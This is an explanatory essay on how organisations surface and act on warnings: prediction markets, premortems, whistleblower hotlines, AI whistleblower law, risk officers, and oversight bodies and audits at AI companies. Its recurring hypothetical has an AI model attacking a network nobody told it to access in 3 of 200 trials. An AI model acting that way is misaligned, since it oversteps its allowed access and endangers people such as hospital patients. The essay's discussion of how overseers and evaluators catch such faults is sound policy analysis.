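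Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a company that makes basic materials. The markets beat expert forecasts at all three, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25 per cent, which makes the typical error up to about 13 per cent smaller. According to the working version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), the improvement at Ford, where professional forecasters predict weekly car sales, could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). The statistical evidence was much stronger at Google, but the rival forecasts there came from product managers who had been asked to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, and who may not have tried as hard.

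*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google's markets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. The estimates in the working version imply that projects priced at a 50 per cent chance of meeting their deadlines had a true chance nearer 25 per cent. People on the project and their friends were more likely to bet on success, perhaps from overconfidence or to impress management. Prizes came to only $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, far less than a good reputation is worth. New employees were optimistic too, and optimism rose on days after Google's share price rose. People who sat within a few feet of one another placed similar bets, so the traders' opinions were not fully independent.

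The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period, as traders gained experience and the less successful ones dropped out. A company that opens a market a month before its first big launch won't have time for this to happen.

A prediction market at Google changed what executives did at least once. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive, and traders bet heavily that it would fail again. A leader said at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management changed the kind of candidate it was looking for and filled the post that quarter.

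Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior management had a prediction market shut down or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. They suggest that a chief executive may dislike a public measure of a project's prospects when those prospects are poor. Companies can also have legitimate reasons to limit these markets. Google ran none on the goals that mattered most to its share price, because the prices would have given its staff inside information.

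Dan Schwarz, who built Google's second internal market in 2020, met milder resistance. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, he recalls showing safety forecasts to a vice-president at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. The vice-president said that the forecasts would help divisions share information, and that this was contrary to his own division's aims. About 15,000 Google employees eventually placed bets, but few managers would devote resources to the market. In 2022 the market held a contest on large language models, with questions mostly about Google's own progress. When OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, Schwarz realised that executives had needed forecasts of what competitors would do.

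### The battery launch in July

The battery company could combine written estimates with a premortem before its July board meeting. Who takes part matters most. If only the top team does, nobody in the room will have seen the hot-room test, and the executives will imagine failures caused by retailers and rivals. The chief executive could therefore invite the test engineer.

Each of the six people writes down the chance that overheating will force a recall within a year. Their estimates are 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 and 40 per cent, which average 10 per cent. A chief executive who would delay the launch only at 20 per cent might go ahead without further discussion, but the 40 comes from the one person who watched the batteries overheat. The chief executive should ask the people with the highest and lowest estimates for their reasons before looking at any average.

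Then he asks everyone to imagine that it is December and the company has recalled every battery. The engineer writes that the cooling plate failed in hot rooms. The head of purchasing writes that the supplier changed the alloy, which had not seemed worth mentioning before. The two reasons are more alarming together than either is alone.

The exercise is wasted if the company just adds both reasons to a list of risks under review. Suppose the chief executive instead orders a hot-room test of 600 more batteries and says beforehand that he will postpone the launch if three or more overheat. If the true rate is 3 in 200, as the first test suggested, the chance of a delay is more than 99 per cent. If the first failures were bad luck and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is only about 2 per cent. Because he set the limit in front of five colleagues, he will find it hard to dismiss the result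 in August.

### What the procedures cost

These procedures take time, most of it after the meeting. The game developers' premortem produced 18 reasons for failure. If each took an engineer two days to check, checking them all would take 36 working days for one plan. A team that doesn't have that much time has to choose which reasons to pursue, and may choose the ones that are easiest to dismiss.

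False alarms can cost more than the failures that correct alarms prevent. Suppose a company plans to launch 104 products, four of which have serious faults that would each do $3 million of damage. Its procedures produce alarms about two of the faulty products and ten of the sound ones. If every alarm leads to a delay that costs $1 million, the company spends $12 million to prevent $6 million of damage. If every alarm leads first to a $50,000 test that reliably separates faulty products from sound ones, the company delays only the two faulty products. It then spends $2.6 million, including $600,000 on tests, to prevent the same damage.

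Staff may also learn to object for show. If a chief executive praises whoever raises the cleverest objection, ambitious people will arrive with one, and he will find it harder to pick out the engineer who is truly worried. He may even come to welcome such meetings because they protect him from blame. After a recall, he can show the board a written record of a devil's advocate attacking the launch for 20 minutes, although everyone present knew that the date would not change.

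## Protected channels and independent power to stop a decision

A chief executive can run a premortem, hear the battery engineer's warning and still keep the launch date. Two other remedies depend less on his goodwill. The company can give the engineer a protected way to reach people above her manager, and it can give someone besides the chief executive the power to stop the launch. Each is weak without the other, because a letter to the board achieves little if the directors merely note it, and a director with a veto won't use it over a fault he doesn't know about.

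### Reporting systems inside companies

Many large companies run a hotline or website where employees can report problems anonymously. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million such reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

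The link is weaker for the number of lawsuits than for their cost. In a 2018 version of the study, firms that used the system one standard deviation more had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018).

Stubben and Welch found that firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits, but the reports may not be the reason. Firms that used their reporting systems more were also more profitable, and in a subsample of larger firms, those with weak governance used theirs less. Careful managers may both promote a hotline and keep their firm out of court. On the other hand, a firm with more misconduct should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide any benefit of reporting. Stubben and Welch think their finding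 fits the idea that reports let managers deal with problems early. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, their data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, so the study compares heavy users with light users and cannot show what happens when a firm without a hotline sets one up.

The reports covered matters such as harassment, theft, accounting and workplace safety. Someone who sees a colleague steal has little doubt that it is wrong, but the battery engineer disagrees with her manager about how much testing is enough. Whoever answers the hotline may refer her concern back to his department. Formal channels can also change what people say. Morrison's 2022 review describes employees who had more access to channels such as suggestion boxes and used them for helpful ideas, but held back things that might disturb the group's harmony.

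### A lawful release that an engineer thinks dangerous

Whistleblower law has mostly protected people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that such protection did not help the employees who signed *A Right to Warn*, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company tests a model that manages customers' computer systems. In 3 of 200 trials, the model attacks a network that nobody told it to access. She thinks a similar attack on a hospital could kill dozens of patients, so she wants the company to delay the release, even though no law forbids releasing the model.

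A whistleblower's legal position depends on where she works and on whether Congress acts. California passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is still a bill in the US Senate. In the European Union, the AI Act extends a 2019 whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the Act.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom may she tell? | The state attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or a colleague with safety duties and the power to act | Her superiors, anyone at the company with the power to act, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress | The company's internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
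| What must she reasonably believe? | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or it has violated SB 53 | The company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or broke federal law | Her information is true and concerns a breach of the rules |
| Does it protect her if the release is lawful? | Yes, if her job covers such risks and the danger is large enough | Yes, if it becomes law | No |

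California's SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a colleague in marketing who saw the same danger would have to rely on older law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The engineer has a case if an attack on a hospital could seriously injure more than 50 people. A chatbot that gave thousands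 of people harmful medical advice, one at a time, would not count.

She may have an easier argument because SB 53 requires a developer with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If her company promised in its framework to hold back any model that attacks other networks in more than 1 per cent of trials, releasing this one would violate SB 53, and she would not have to show that anyone might die. Precise promises therefore protect employees better than vague ones, so companies have a reason to keep their promises vague.

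These large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for the same employees, who need only a good-faith belief in the danger to use it. The company must tell the sender each month what it has done about the report, so the channel should ease the sense that speaking up is futile as well as the fear of doing it. The company must also share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. But if it shares them only once a quarter, and the engineer writes three weeks before the release, the chance that the directors see her report in time is about 23 per cent (21 days out of 91).

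The federal bill sets no minimum number of victims and covers current staff, former employees and contractors. If her company dismissed her for making a protected report, she could win her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation. She could not sign these rights away in an exit agreement. The bill does not mention unvested equity, so a court would have to decide whether she could recover shares worth far more than her salary. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

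The EU directive requires organisations with at least 50 staff to set up internal reporting channels, according to the anti-corruption centre U4. An engineer in the company's Paris office could also go directly to a public authority, and to the press if the authority failed to act or the danger was imminent. She would need a breach to report, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. She could argue that releasing the model without more tests breaks that duty, even though the release appears lawful.

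### Proving retaliation

An employer that dismisses a critic can usually give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues cite a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies the reason it gave, and outsiders are unlikely to find out who is right.

SB 53 makes such cases easier for employees to win. The engineer must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues.

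Winning the case would protect her income but might not stop the release. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the safety framework and reporting rules, a maximum that legislators cut from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. SB 53 does not let the attorney general halt a model that is dangerous but lawful. If delaying a model would cost the company $1 billion, it would lose less by paying a $1 million fine than by waiting.

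### Risk officers who answer to the board

A company can appoint a senior employee to look for risks and give her the power to stop a decision. Banks usually call this person the chief risk officer. If the chief executive appoints her, sets her bonus and can dismiss her, she has the same reasons to agree with him as any other executive. She is more independent if she reports to the board, and if the board sets her pay, meets her without the chief executive, and is the only body that can dismiss her. She may also have the right to block a decision until the board votes on it.

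Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management from six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
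- how his or her pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They measured tail risk, the danger of very large losses, by how much a bank's shares fell on the worst 5 per cent of trading days. The average fall was 4.7 per cent. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was between 5.4 and 13.2 per cent lower, depending on the method, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.4 or 4.1 per cent. Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

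Cautious banks may both choose safer investments and pay their risk officers well. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation: banks that did badly in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. But the link between stronger risk management and lower tail risk still held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. They concluded that culture and risk management probably both matter.

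Simply having a chief risk officer seems to achieve little. Only 40 per cent of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, when many were in serious trouble. Over the whole period, the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time. The index also does not record whether the risk officer reported to the board or could veto anything, so the study is better evidence for giving risk officers status than for any particular reporting line. Credit Suisse's separate risk department let Archegos keep breaching its limits.

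### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some power over safety to people who do not work for the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of members of its board. Altman belonged to it at first but left in September 2024, when OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied with the model's safety. In October 2025, OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that kept the committee's power to halt releases.

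The committee can therefore stop a launch the chief executive wants, which is what the battery company's engineer needs someone to do, but it is harder to tell whether it would. The public account of how OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra does not establish who made the decision, so it is not evidence that the committee has ever overruled management. The committee's members are also directors, so they have a director's usual reasons to defer.

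Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works more slowly. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their own successors under the arrangement the company described in 2023. The trustees can elect a majority of the company's directors but cannot block a model's release themselves. If they thought a release was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which would be little help if the launch were a week away. The threat of replacement may still make directors more careful over several years. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

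Both bodies depend heavily on what management tells them. OpenAI's executives brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and the trustees do not work inside Anthropic. Adding overseers does not solve this. Suppose a company's executives leave a serious fault out of their summary half the time, and any overseer who learns of a fault has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the launch. Three overseers who read the same summary will stop a faulty model about 50 per cent of the time (0.5 × (1 − 0.2³)). One overseer who reads the test results herself will stop it 80 per cent of the time.

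Employees can give overseers a source of information besides management. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. Korbak and colleagues said that Balesni had been discussing his proposal for limits on hard-to-monitor models with board members and senior executives. Some staff could evidently reach directors without going through every layer of management. But that access did not prevent his dismissal, whatever the reason for it, and an employee without such contacts would need a formal right to write to the committee.

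### Outside evaluators and audits

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Korbak and colleagues, who urged OpenAI to keep the commitment, Altman committed to giving evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in evaluators.

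An embedded evaluator can compare the executives' summary with the test results, which a committee that meets a few times a year can hardly do. But she can't stop a release, and a company that made a voluntary promise can withdraw it. It can also redact some of her findings, as METR said OpenAI had done. Late in the drafting of California's SB 53, legislators removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, so an evaluator who warns the attorney general may not be covered. An employee who warns an evaluator may not be covered either, because the law's list of people to whom employees may report dangers does not include outside evaluators.

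Legislation could make outside checks compulsory. Illinois law requires audits of frontier AI developers, but Congress may replace it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal law that would require outside audits twice a year and set penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Eight weeks of noncompliance could cost a company $56 million, a much stronger incentive to comply than a single $1 million fine.

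The FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic AI risk introduced in July, would create an official to license independent assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would give someone outside the company a source of information and the power to act on it. The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

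*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill in November so that it would override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. If it passed in that form, Illinois could keep its own audits as long as they were at least as strict as the federal ones.

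Even without such a law, the American government has already held back a model. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and officials approved customers one at a time, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. He welcomed the intervention but noted that the government had no defined standard for a safe model. An outsider can evidently stop even a powerful company, but without a standard the company cannot tell what it must fix, and employees with a warning do not know what evidence would count.

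### Objections and replies

Outside oversight can spread dangerous information. An employee who explains how a model helped to design a weapon, or where a company's security is weak, may cause the harm she wants to prevent. SB 53 reduces this risk by limiting whom she may tell and exempting her report from public-records requests. The attorney general must also strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before passing the report on. But the narrow list of recipients leaves out evaluators who may understand the danger better than a government lawyer does.

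Some complaints will be malicious. An employee who expects to lose her job might report a danger so that her dismissal looks like retaliation, or a manager might try to sink a rival's project. A company can often check the claim without judging the motive. If someone reports anonymously that a model attacked other networks in 3 of 200 trials, testers can repeat the trials, and the result won't depend on who made the report. When a personal accusation can't be tested this way, records from before the complaint can help by showing that a manager was already unhappy with the employee's work. SB 53 still allows a company to discipline the employee for conduct unrelated to the complaint.

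An independent veto also slows decisions, and a risk officer whom the board blames only for disasters will use it too often. Companies can limit the delay by giving her a temporary hold instead of a permanent veto. In the battery example, an eight-week delay costs $1 million, so a two-week hold costs about $250,000 if the cost is spread evenly. If a faulty launch would do $3 million of damage, the hold is worthwhile when it has more than about an 8 per cent chance of revealing and preventing the fault. The board can then decide once it has the results. It can also judge her on all her holds, including those that found nothing, which gives her a reason to save them for serious doubts.

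The hardest problem is that overseers may also come to defer to leaders. The newsletter Transformer, in the same issue as Hashim's piece, compared AI companies' hiring of outside experts to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they oversee. It reported that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor of philosophy, political science or economics. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the company she is evaluating, and one who works there for years may also come to share its assumptions.

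Rules can weaken these incentives. A regulator can choose the auditor and pay her from a fee charged to all developers, forbid her to join a company she has recently audited, and replace her after a few years, though a new auditor needs months to learn how the company works. A regulator can also test an auditor by having a small team plant known faults in a model before she examines it. If she reports only 6 of 10 faults, the regulator knows how much to trust her next clean report, but it still has to find out whether she missed the other four or kept quiet about them.
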